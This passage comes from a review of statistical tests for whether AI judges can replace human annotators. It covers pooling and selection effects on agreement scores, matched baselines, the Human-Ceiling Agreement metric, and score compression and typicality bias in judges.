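Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers and could set the judge's error rate above or below the people's. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the judges that made fewer errors than people and about 1% of those that made more. At any given rate of false passes, it passed more of the judges that made fewer errors than people than the alt-test did. When the simulated people leaned toward the same wrong label and the judge didn't, the alt-test passed 18% of the judges that made more errors than people, while the new test passed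 2%.

There is also some evidence that passing the test tracks accuracy. One of the datasets, used for image classification, comes with correct labels. On that dataset, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings when they reasoned step by step before answering. The number rose to 95 when a pass with any of up to five prompting techniques counted. This second test is more lenient than it looks, because each judge had several chances to pass.

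The outcome depended mostly on the task. With the default prompt, every judge passed the test on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed it on ratings of hate speech, loneliness or persuasiveness. On persuasiveness, people reached an alpha of 0.31, and each of the 11 judges lowered it to 0.18 or less. GPT-5-mini predicted majorities very well in the study by Bamberger and colleagues, but the judges and tasks were different, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

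Omar and colleagues could also apply the alt-test to nine of their datasets, with an ε of 0.1. The two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 pairings. They passed nearly the same number of judges (44 for the new test and 42 for the alt-test), but they disagreed sharply on some subjective tasks. On irony, the new test passed nine judges and the alt-test passed none. On the safety of chatbot conversations, the new test passed four and the alt-test passed nine. Nobody knows which verdicts are right, because these tasks have no correct labels.

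### Large groups, small groups and raters who barely agree

In the simulations described so far, every item had one right answer. Omar and colleagues also simulated raters who belonged to two groups, each with its own right answer for every item. The split ranged from nine raters in one group and one in the other to five in each.

A judge that followed the larger group of raters usually passed, and could pass even with somewhat more errors than the human raters made. When the larger group dominated the pool, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters.

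For researchers who want a judge to represent each group of raters, Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group. They tried this on DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when tested against the whole pool: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Of these, only Gemma, a small open model, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

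The failures were narrow, and a judge that has to pass 13 tests is likely to fail one by chance. But three judges failing in the same group looks like more than chance, although the judges may share errors. The Latinx raters were also the most consistent of the 13 groups, with an alpha of 0.25, so unusual inconsistency among them doesn't explain the failures.

Another problem is that the margin grows as people disagree more, so a judge that answers at random can pass when human ratings are close to random. In simulations, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. A judge that always gave the most common label passed in up to 32% of runs, and only when human alpha was near zero.

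Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that threshold. All five are about either people's preferences between generated images, videos, web pages or voices, or the quality of synthetic speech. DICES-350, the dataset on chatbot safety, is at the threshold, with an alpha of 0.20.

### Judges that agree more than people do

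In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. But when people hold different views, a judge that always sides with the larger group also raises agreement.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether a judge is indistinguishable from a human rater. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test replaces each member of a human panel with the judge in turn and compares the average agreement of the mixed panels with that of the human panel. The judge passes only if the two are equal within a margin, so it can fail by agreeing too much as well as too little. The margin is the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people who rated the same items, multiplied by a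 factor that the researcher chooses.

Only DICES-350 had the two groups of raters that this test needs, and two of the 11 judges passed on it. Gemma 3 12B, the only judge acceptable to every demographic group, failed this test of resemblance to people because it agreed with them too closely. It would have passed if the test had checked only for a drop in agreement.

Omar and colleagues offer a similar variant of their own test, in which a judge fails if it raises alpha by more than the margin. With the default settings, this cuts the pass rate from 98% to 3% for simulated judges that make fewer errors than people. The variant also needs much more data. Even with a wider margin and 300 items, judges that were exactly as error-prone as people passed only about half the time.

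Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, sorted judges into types. Fifty-four models and three trained experts scored whether 1,994 AI-generated answers matched a reference answer, with half marks for partial matches. Thirty-six models passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The researchers then calculated each model's average kappa with the individual experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with each other. They expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average.

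Han and colleagues called the 23 models within one standard deviation "human-like" and the four models above that range "super-consistent". Both types are in the top tier. They say super-consistent judges may be more reliable than any single person, or may ignore subtleties that lead people to disagree, and that the benchmark can't show which. They suggest human-like judges for content moderation and ethical assessment, and super-consistent ones for standardised testing.

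The categories are less reliable than they sound. The standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of experts. The four super-consistent models had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, compared with an average of 0.801 between experts. One of these models had a slightly lower kappa than GPT-4.5, which is classed as human-like with a kappa of 0.806.

| Test | What happens to a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other |
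|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | It passes |
| AltRA-Test | It passes |
| AltRA-Test, equivalence variant | It fails if the increase exceeds the margin |
| Statistical Turing Test | It fails if the increase exceeds the margin |
| *Judge's Verdict* | It joins the top tier as "super-consistent" |

Tests that fail a judge for agreeing too much still don't protect minority views, because they measure how much the judge disagrees with people overall. A judge can reach the human level of disagreement by siding with the majority and making random mistakes. Han and colleagues write that human-like judges preserve natural human variation, but their z-scores don't show whether those judges disagree with the experts on the answers the experts themselves disagree about.

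### The defence that raters share a signal

Omar and colleagues answer the objection about minority views by limiting what their test is for. They argue that most projects use human ratings to train, evaluate or judge models, and need one target per item. A test for these projects should therefore check whether the judge preserves the signal that raters share. For studies of disagreement itself, they recommend the group-wise and equivalence variants instead.

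This is a fair defence of many decisions. A team that needs star ratings for thousands of restaurant reviews can use the test to decide whether to add a judge's rating or hire another crowdworker from the same pool. The same goes for labelling images or comparing chatbots by their average quality, provided people agree enough to give a signal. In these cases, the team would have reduced the ratings to a single label anyway.

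The defence doesn't cover decisions about whether the shared signal is correct. Omar and colleagues say their test can't detect errors that the judge and the raters share. The defence also doesn't apply to a safety review in which one person's objection is reason enough to look again, because such a review doesn't aim for one pooled answer per item.

The test also covers only partial replacement, while many researchers intend to replace the whole panel with the judge. In the panels that Omar and colleagues tested, people still gave two of the three ratings for each item. The test doesn't compare the judge's label with the label that three people would have produced together.

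## How pooled labels and disputed items inflate a judge's score

Most papers that use an AI judge report how well the judge agrees with the pooled human label and how well the raters agree with each other, rather than running a formal replacement test. They treat the judge as equal to a person if the first number is about as high as the second. This comparison favors the judge because a pooled label is easier to match than one person's rating. The judge's advantage over the raters also tends to be largest on disputed items, where agreement between people is low by definition.

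*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) shows the pattern on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered 20 times per pair, and the researchers took its most common answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Sentence pairs | Share of the set | People with each other | Judge with the majority label |
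|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole set, the judge looks slightly better than people. It agrees with the majority much less often on disputed pairs than on unanimous ones, but people's agreement with each other drops even more, so the judge goes from 0.17 behind people on unanimous pairs to 0.33 ahead on disputed ones.

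Elangovan and colleagues argue that a judge that really tracked the majority would match it almost perfectly when all five people agree. Errors on those items are also the easiest to recognise. In SNLI, a similar dataset, all five raters agreed that if three women in dress suits walk by a building, three women are travelling by foot. The small model Llama 3.1 8B answered every time that this didn't follow.

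The judge's lead over human raters on the most disputed items largely disappears when the raters are also scored against the majority label. When five raters split three to two, only four of the ten possible pairs of raters agree (40%), but three of the five raters (60%) match the majority label. Claude 3 Sonnet matched it on 61% of these items, about as often as the average rater.

### What pooling does to agreement

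*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of language learners' speech, shows how much pooling can matter. It uses data in which 80 trained raters each scored all 140 items. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, but individual raters correlated at about 0.6 on average with the panel's mean score. If the paper reported only the 0.39, a judge that correlated at 0.5 with the panel mean would seem to beat people, although it would do worse than the average rater.

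If all raters are about equally reliable, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation between two raters, and c the correlation between the judge and one rater. Then:

judge's correlation with the mean of k raters = c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Suppose a judge is exactly as good as one more rater, so that c and r are both 0.39. Its correlation is 0.51 with the mean of three raters and 0.62 with the mean of 80, just because the target changed. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Scoring judges against a three-rater mean raised their correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human figure of 0.474, but this lead disappeared when people were also scored against a pooled target.

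This mismatch is common. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) measures human agreement as the average correlation between pairs of its three raters, but measures the judge's agreement as its correlation with their consensus. On these measures, a judge no better than a fourth rater should agree with the consensus more than the raters agree with one another, although the paper argues that a judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. The benchmark of scientific laws by Huang and colleagues has the same mismatch, while *Eudaimonia* avoids it by comparing the judge with one person at a time.

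Pooling raises agreement whether the pooled labels come from people or from models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that pooling human labels raised alpha between models and people by 0.08, and that replacing the individual models with their majority vote raised it by 0.07. The paper warns that higher agreement need not mean better labels, since a majority vote can override a minority reading that is just as defensible.

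When a judge is scored against pooled labels, a fair human comparison is the matched baseline, which measures how well held-out raters agree with the pooled ratings of the rest. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both this baseline and a higher ceiling, the correlation that a judge with no random error could reach with the imperfect human average. In the speech study, the two figures are about 0.6 and 0.99, so a judge can beat the average rater and still fall far short of the ceiling. The baseline in that study also depends on which average is used. The median rater's correlation with the panel was 0.73, while the mean was 0.62, presumably because a few weak raters pulled the mean down.

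### Why people score badly on disputed items

The matched baseline has its own problem when researchers select items because raters disagreed on them. Suppose five raters split three to two on a sentence pair. If the researcher holds out one of the three, the remaining raters are tied two to two. If the researcher holds out one of the two, the remaining raters favor the other label three to one. No held-out rater can match a clear majority on this item, however careful they were, but the judge can, because it is scored against the original three-to-two majority.

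Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose three raters give a summary 2, 3 and 5 out of 5. The rater who gave 2 is compared with the median of the other two scores, which is 4, and misses by two points. The rater who gave 5 is compared with a median of 2.5 and misses by two and a half. A judge that answers 4 is compared with the median of all three scores, which is 3, and misses by one.

Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating two people and a random labeller answering yes-or-no questions, varying how often the people disagreed. The random labeller agrees with each person half the time, whether or not the item is disputed, while the two people agree with each other only on the undisputed items. Once more than half the items are disputed, the random labeller agrees with each person more than they agree with each other. In the simulations, it could appear to outperform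 people when disputed items were common, but its weakness became obvious as the share of undisputed items grew.

Real judges show both effects at once. Elangovan and colleagues used a Mistral model to judge the coherence of SummEval summaries. Its alpha with the three experts' median was 0.49, compared with 0.55 among the experts. On the most disputed summaries, the judge's alpha was 0.55 and the experts' was 0.19. When the researchers replaced the median with the rating of one randomly chosen expert, the judge's 0.55 fell below 0.40. Pooling therefore accounted for a large part of the judge's lead on these summaries, and selecting disputed summaries may account for much of the rest.

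Not every judge matches people on disputed items, though. On the chatbot-safety conversations in DICES-350, Llama 3 70B did worse than people even on the ones people disagreed about most.

### Three benchmarks with a matched baseline

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects on three software benchmarks, using the scores of the judge that each benchmark's original study found best.

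- **Code summaries:** Three raters scored each of 1,163 short descriptions of Java or Python code from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- **Commit messages:** Six volunteers scored 400 notes that programmers had written to accompany changes to code. They gave each note 0 to 4 for how well it describes what changed and 0 to 4 for how well it explains why. The judge was GPT-4.
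- **Readability:** Nine computer science students scored 124 pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. The judge was Mistral Large.

The pooled label is the median rating. He and colleagues measured the judge's shortfall in three ways, using Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores each time:

raw gap = raters' agreement with each other − judge's agreement with the pooled label

matched gap = held-out raters' agreement with the median of the rest − judge's agreement with the pooled label

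pairwise gap = average agreement between two raters − average agreement between the judge and one rater

A negative gap means the judge is ahead. For the matched gap, the researchers hold out each rater in turn and pair that person's rating with the median of the other five. This gives 2,400 pairs for the commit messages, and the researchers calculate a single alpha from all of them.

They also sorted the items by how much people disagreed. A code summary counts as disputed if all three raters gave different scores, and a commit message if its scores span at least two points. Only 3% to 12% of code summaries are disputed, depending on the criterion and the programming language, but 45% to 50% of commit messages are. The overall alpha of 0.69 between people on how well the messages explain why a change was made therefore hides an alpha of only 0.40 on the disputed half.

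| Items | People with each other | Held-out rater with the rest | Judge with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages (what), all | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages (why), all | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages (why), disputed | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Readability, all | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Java summaries (adequacy), disputed | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Python summaries (adequacy), disputed | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

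Mistral Large appears to beat people on readability when compared with the first column but falls behind when compared with the second, though the latter difference is not statistically significant. The judge is behind the matched baseline by 0.03 to 0.30 in all nine overall comparisons, counting each criterion separately and, for the summaries, each language separately. The pairwise gap also favours people in all nine and is statistically significant in eight.

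The original commit-message study, *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), compared GPT-4's correlation with the raters' mean to the correlations between pairs of raters. According to He and colleagues, it took the similar figures as evidence of comparable performance. That conclusion nearly holds for how well messages explain why a change was made, where GPT-4 is only 0.03 short of the matched baseline, but GPT-4 is 0.24 short for how well they describe what changed.

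### A person in the judge's place

On how well disputed commit messages explain why a change was made, GPT-4 has a raw lead of 0.24 over people. Scoring held-out raters against the rest of the panel raises the human figure from 0.40 to 0.57 and cuts the lead to 0.06, which is no longer statistically significant.

To remove the effect of selection, He and colleagues divided the six raters into two groups of three. They used one group's ratings to identify disputed messages and drew the pooled label and the held-out raters from the other, so nobody's rating was used both to select an item and to calculate the human score. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across all 20 possible choices of the first group. In another check, they used five raters' ratings to pick the disputed messages and to set the target for both GPT-4 and the sixth rater. The sixth rater was ahead by 0.04, but the confidence interval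 included zero.

GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison. But the researchers picked these messages because the raters disagreed about them, which also lowers the pairwise figure for humans.

The code summaries have only three raters, too few to split into two groups. A matched baseline also helps little, because the median of two ratings is almost as noisy as a single rating. Even after matching, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 for content adequacy on disputed summaries in both Java and Python. He and colleagues therefore held out one rater to act as the judge in GPT-4-turbo's place, and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed and to provide the human baseline. They repeated this for each rater and averaged the results.

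The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. The judges came from the same panel as the raters they appeared to beat, so the lead can't reflect better judgment. It arises because the selection required the other two raters to disagree but did not depend on the judge's ratings.

The leads of 0.43 and 0.48 come from slightly different sets of summaries, because the control counts a summary as disputed when two particular raters disagree. When GPT-4-turbo was scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, it led by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. The human judge did better than the model in both languages.

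Selection also makes people look too good on undisputed items. If a researcher keeps only the items on which all raters agree, their alpha is 1.00 by definition, but a new rater would probably agree with them less. On commit messages selected because five raters agreed, the sixth rater's alpha with those five was 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the sixth rater. On readability, however, leaving a rater out of the selection in the same way cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. Elangovan and colleagues' gap of 0.17 on unanimous MNLI pairs shows that the judge did not simply reproduce the majority label, but it probably exaggerates how far the judge was behind a typical person.

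### Newer models and teams of agents

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Over all items, each of the three fell significantly below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons. On disputed commit messages, their alphas for explaining why were between 0.50 and 0.56. None exceeds the 0.57 that a held-out rater reaches, though all are above the 0.40 that people reach with each other.

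The newer models did not consistently beat the older judges either. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on what a commit message describes (0.54 against 0.41) but less on why (0.60 against 0.75). The researchers reused prompts that the original teams had tried out on older models, so the newer models might do better with other prompts. Lower agreement also doesn't prove worse judgment, because a model that notices faults the volunteers missed would lose points for it.

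Some multi-agent judges reached the matched baseline. CodeVisionary has several agents score an item separately and then negotiate a final score, and SE-Jury combines the verdicts of several judging strategies. He and colleagues ran both on GPT-5.4-mini to limit the cost.

| Criterion, all items | Matched baseline | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
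| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Commit messages (why) | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.04 |

On readability, neither CodeVisionary nor SE-Jury differed significantly from the baseline in the main analysis, but CodeVisionary's lead became significant when the judge and the held-out rater were compared against exactly the same target. CodeVisionary also matched people on conciseness, where SE-Jury did worse than chance, but it was nearly useless on fluency in Java. A good result on one criterion is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

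### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Researchers who want to rank several judges usually need one number. He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which compares the judge with individual raters and gives more weight to items on which people agree. It uses three average distances for each item:

- C is the distance between two raters.
- D is the distance between the judge and a rater.
- R is the distance between a random scorer and a rater. The random scorer ignores the item and gives each score as often as people gave it across the whole benchmark.

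The item's weight, w, is R − C, or zero if that is negative. The score adds up the judge's improvement over random scoring and divides it by the people's improvement:

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

Random scoring gives 0, and being as close to individual raters as they are to each other gives 1. He and colleagues work through three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where people overall used every score equally often:

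| Ratings | C | R | Weight | Judge's score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | no effect |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. If the judge had given the first item a 5, its HCA would have been 1.05. Even one-to-one comparisons reward predicting the average, so a judge that always gives the majority score can still score higher than the human reference. He and colleagues note that a score above 1 does not necessarily mean more accurate judgment.

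By this measure, GPT-4 scores 0.75 on the "what" of commit messages and 0.87 on the "why", and GPT-4-turbo scores 0.57 on content adequacy in Java and 0.66 in Python. SE-Jury scores −0.97 on conciseness in Java, far worse than random. On readability, CodeVisionary scores 1.13 and the older model Claude 3 Sonnet scores 1.01, but the students agreed so little that the human reference is barely better than random scoring. As a warning sign, the paper reports the average weight divided by the average distance between raters, which is 0.19 for readability and 2.30 for content adequacy in Java.

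HCA handles disputed items mostly by giving them little or no weight. Disputed messages make up half of the "why" ratings but carry 17% of the weight, and depending on the criterion, 4% to 34% of items carry none. The judge could give any answer on the summary rated 1, 3 and 5 without changing its own HCA score. He and colleagues recommend reporting HCA alongside separate results for each level of disagreement, and keeping people in charge of disputed items.

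Their conclusions rest on three software benchmarks with panels of three to nine people, so judges may do better or worse elsewhere.

### Where models do match people

Judges sometimes do well in fair comparisons. The GPT-5 judge in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* beat most participants, even though each participant was also compared with the mean of a group. Nobody had picked the items because people disagreed about them, so neither pooling nor selection can explain the result.

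In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the paper's three authors and 13 models applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Each question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, had two possible answers. The main analysis compares models with one person at a time, so pooling doesn't inflate the results. In the seven studies on which people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and 12 of the 13 models. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

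In the second result, all 12 of those models seem to do better than people, possibly in part because the researchers sorted the studies by the same human alphas they then used as the baseline. This could make people look worse in the low-agreement half and better in the other. Averaged over both halves, people's alpha is about 0.45, and each model's is between 0.38 and 0.54. This supports the paper's claim that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

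The study also held out one person and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the high-agreement studies, the models matched the held-out person on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they didn't. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the third, so their average match rate is always 50%. The models' 66% therefore doesn't show that they are better than people on hard texts. The paper uses the drop to argue that the same texts are hard for models and people, and other evidence in the paper supports this. Outside experts in the subject agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the 13 models agreed most, and 60% of the time where the models agreed least.

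The three coders had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more and be harder to match. In one study of political and military texts, researchers rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and alpha between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them, but two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer rules.

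## Why judges drift toward middling scores and typical answers

A judge that does well in a fair comparison with people can still fail on unusual items. Its scores may bunch around the average, making the best and worst items hard to pick out, a problem called compression. It may also favour conventional text over unconventional text of the same quality, which researchers call typicality bias. A judge can have either problem without the other. For example, it may give every story a 6 except the strangest, which gets a 7, or it may use the whole scale but give clichéd stories the highest scores.

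### Why the best guess is close to the average

Suppose a judge scores chatbot replies for harmfulness from 0 to 9, and the researcher measures its error as the squared difference between its score and the reply's true average rating across the rater pool. Replies that look equally harmful to the judge have different true averages, so it can't determine each one exactly. Its expected squared error is lowest if it gives all of those replies the mean of their true averages.

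Write T for a reply's true average and J for the judge's score. Under this strategy, the remaining error T − J has no correlation with J, since any correlation would let the judge reduce its error by adjusting its scores. The covariance of J and T therefore equals the variance of J, and their correlation simplifies to a ratio of spreads:

r = cov(J, T) / (SD of J × SD of T) = SD of J / SD of T

If a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with the true averages, they therefore have only 60% as much spread. Scores for extreme replies shrink further toward the mean, because the judge fails to recognise some of those replies as extreme. If the scores and true averages follow a normal distribution, a reply whose true average is z standard deviations from the mean gets a score that is, on average, r² × z standard deviations from it. With r = 0.6, a reply two standard deviations from the mean gets an average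 score about 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 standard deviations from it.

Suppose the true averages have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a developer wants to review every reply with a true average of 6 or more. Out of 10,000 replies, about 228 qualify. The judge gives a reply with a true average of exactly 6 a score of about 4.1, and it scores only about four of the 10,000 replies at 6 or more.

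| Rule for sending a reply to review | Replies sent | Harmful replies caught, out of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score is at least 6 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Rescaled score is at least 6 | 228 | 55 |
| Judge's score is at least 3.3 | 3,700 | 206 |

Rescaling divides each score's distance from the mean by 0.6, which restores the full range. The judge then flags the right number of replies, but three quarters of those it flags are the wrong ones, because rescaling leaves the order of the replies unchanged. Rescaling has the same effect as lowering the cutoff on the original scores from 6 to 4.8. The developer has to review more than a third of all replies to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

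This judge would pass many of the comparisons with individual raters. Its typical error is 1.2 points, so if people deviate from the true average by 2 points, it has a lower expected squared error than a person.

### Forty-two judges in Indian languages

A prompted language model won't necessarily behave like the ideal judge in this derivation, because it may not have been trained to minimise squared error on these scores. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how widely 42 real judges spread their scores when rating AI answers in Indian languages. Of these judges, 15 were base models and 27 were variants made by further training or different prompting.

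One benchmark contains 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life, in eight languages. Three people rated each answer on task quality (whether it meets checkable requirements), linguistic acceptability (whether it sounds natural to a native speaker) and hallucinations (whether it contains unsupported content). Five of the judges also scored these answers. In the table, the first two columns show correlations between individual raters, and the last three show spread as a multiple of one rater's spread. The study does not report the values in the final two columns, which are calculated from the human correlations.

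| Criterion | People with each other | Judges with a person | Judges' spread | Spread of a three-rater mean | Spread of a mean of very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

On task quality, the judges agree with people 88% as well as people agree with each other. On the two subjective criteria, the figures are only 58% and 66%. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each judge and a held-out rater with the mean of the other two raters. They report the results as angles, where 90° means no correlation. On linguistic acceptability, the angles were 75.4° for the judges and 64.4° for the held-out raters, which correspond to correlations of about 0.25 and 0.43.

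The agreement gap on subjective criteria is therefore solid. The evidence for compression is much weaker than the spread ratios make it look, because the study divides the judges' spread by that of a single rater. Averages always vary less than individual ratings do, since personal deviations partly cancel. If raters correlate at ρ and have equal spreads, the mean of k raters has this spread relative to one of them:

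√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With three raters and ρ = 0.36, that gives 0.76, so the judges' 0.73 and 0.78 on the subjective criteria are about what averaging three people's scores would produce. With very many raters the figure falls to √ρ, or 0.60, so the judges' scores on these criteria vary more than the true averages do. On task quality, the two vary by almost the same amount.

The derivation gives an even lower figure. If a judge minimised squared error, the ratio of its spread to a single rater's would equal its correlation with a single rater. For these judges, that ratio would be 0.42 on task quality and 0.21 and 0.24 on the subjective criteria. Their actual spread on the subjective criteria is more than three times as wide. Some of the excess arises because the scales have only two or three levels, so a judge can't give finely graded averages. But on this benchmark, the judges' scores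 seem too spread out for how well they predict people's ratings, rather than too close to the middle.

Compression looks more serious on the other benchmark, which contains answers to community health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Fourteen base models scored the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and the spread of their scores averaged about 0.44 of the human spread. Averaging alone could produce this figure if the ratings of two people correlated at only about 0.19. The benchmark merges the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which, so there is no way to calculate that correlation. The judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, which is a bigger problem than their narrow range.

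Mukherjee and colleagues then tried to improve three open models on the health questions. Training on human ratings and preferences raised the average spread of the models' scores from 0.32 to 1.08 times the human spread, but their correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. On accuracy, the trained judges spread their scores more than twice as widely as people did. On completeness, their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.134 to 0.079. Much of the added spread in two of the model families came from exaggerating their existing rankings, and most of the remaining change was unrelated to human ratings.

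Rescaling did no better. When Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted the judges' scores on the eight-language benchmark to match the distribution of human scores, the angles changed by at most 0.13°. On the health questions, rescaling the trained judges' scores never matched the best correlation, 0.18, which one of the three models reached when its prompt included answers that people had already rated.

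The judges agreed with each other on the subjective criteria about as well as people did (0.36 and 0.35), but they seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. In some of the study's health answers, the judges' scores follow medical completeness, while people care more about whether patients can afford the treatment and whether the answer reassures them. Averaging two judges is enough to do better than a held-out rater on task quality, but on the subjective criteria even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall short, according to the study's extrapolation.

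### Other patterns in judges' scores

A common complaint about AI judges is that they avoid the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies that report this and points out that it becomes a patient-safety issue when models score clinical scales. The worry is reasonable, since urgent cases tend to be at one end.

Some judges do the opposite. In the 90-society study of social norms by Eriksson and colleagues, the models' ratings were more spread out than the human averages. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the judge's ratings of biased answers covered a wider range than people's. The paper attributes this partly to people having read summaries while the judge read the full answers. Judges can also compress their scores at the top of the scale rather than the middle. Some of the trained judges in the Indian-language study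 put nearly every answer in the highest category.

A wider range of scores isn't a sign of a better judge, either. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges and a group of crowdworkers with experts who had rated summaries on four criteria. The crowdworkers' most common rating was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' and the judges' most common ratings changed with the criterion. On three of the four criteria, both judges agreed with the experts much better than the crowdworkers' median did.

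The exception was fluency, where the judges' agreement with the experts was negative. Yet simple statistical models fitted to the judges' internal activations predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. The derivation above assumes that a judge's score is its best estimate. But on fluency, the judges' activations apparently contained useful information that was missing from their scores, and adjusting the scores alone cannot recover it.

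*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that several judges all scored lower than human raters on criteria whose meaning depends on something outside the text, such as how learners' essays usually read. The judges may be reluctant to give top marks, they may have been trained similarly, or they may read the criteria literally without knowing the raters' conventions. The paper's data can't separate these explanations.

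### A preference for probable text

Compressed scores can't show which answers a judge favours, so researchers need to compare answers of similar quality that differ in how conventional they are. They usually measure how conventional a text is by the probability a language model assigns to each word.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used this measure on human ratings. Their hypothesis comes from psychology, where experiments suggest that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the score that an answer receives as:

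score = true usefulness + α × log-probability of the text + noise

If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An answer's chance of being rated the more helpful of its pair rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its relative typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

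Four more datasets show the same pattern. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from each, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for one of these datasets, so that result is direct evidence about an AI judge.

There is strong evidence that raters choose more probable text, but it doesn't establish that they choose it because it's typical. The answers in each HelpSteer pair are matched only on correctness, so the more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, and therefore more helpful. The other four comparisons don't control for quality at all.

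A small α can have a large effect once developers use the ratings for training. A common method maximises the score while penalising the model for moving away from its base version, with a penalty of strength β. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting probabilities are proportional to:

(base probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

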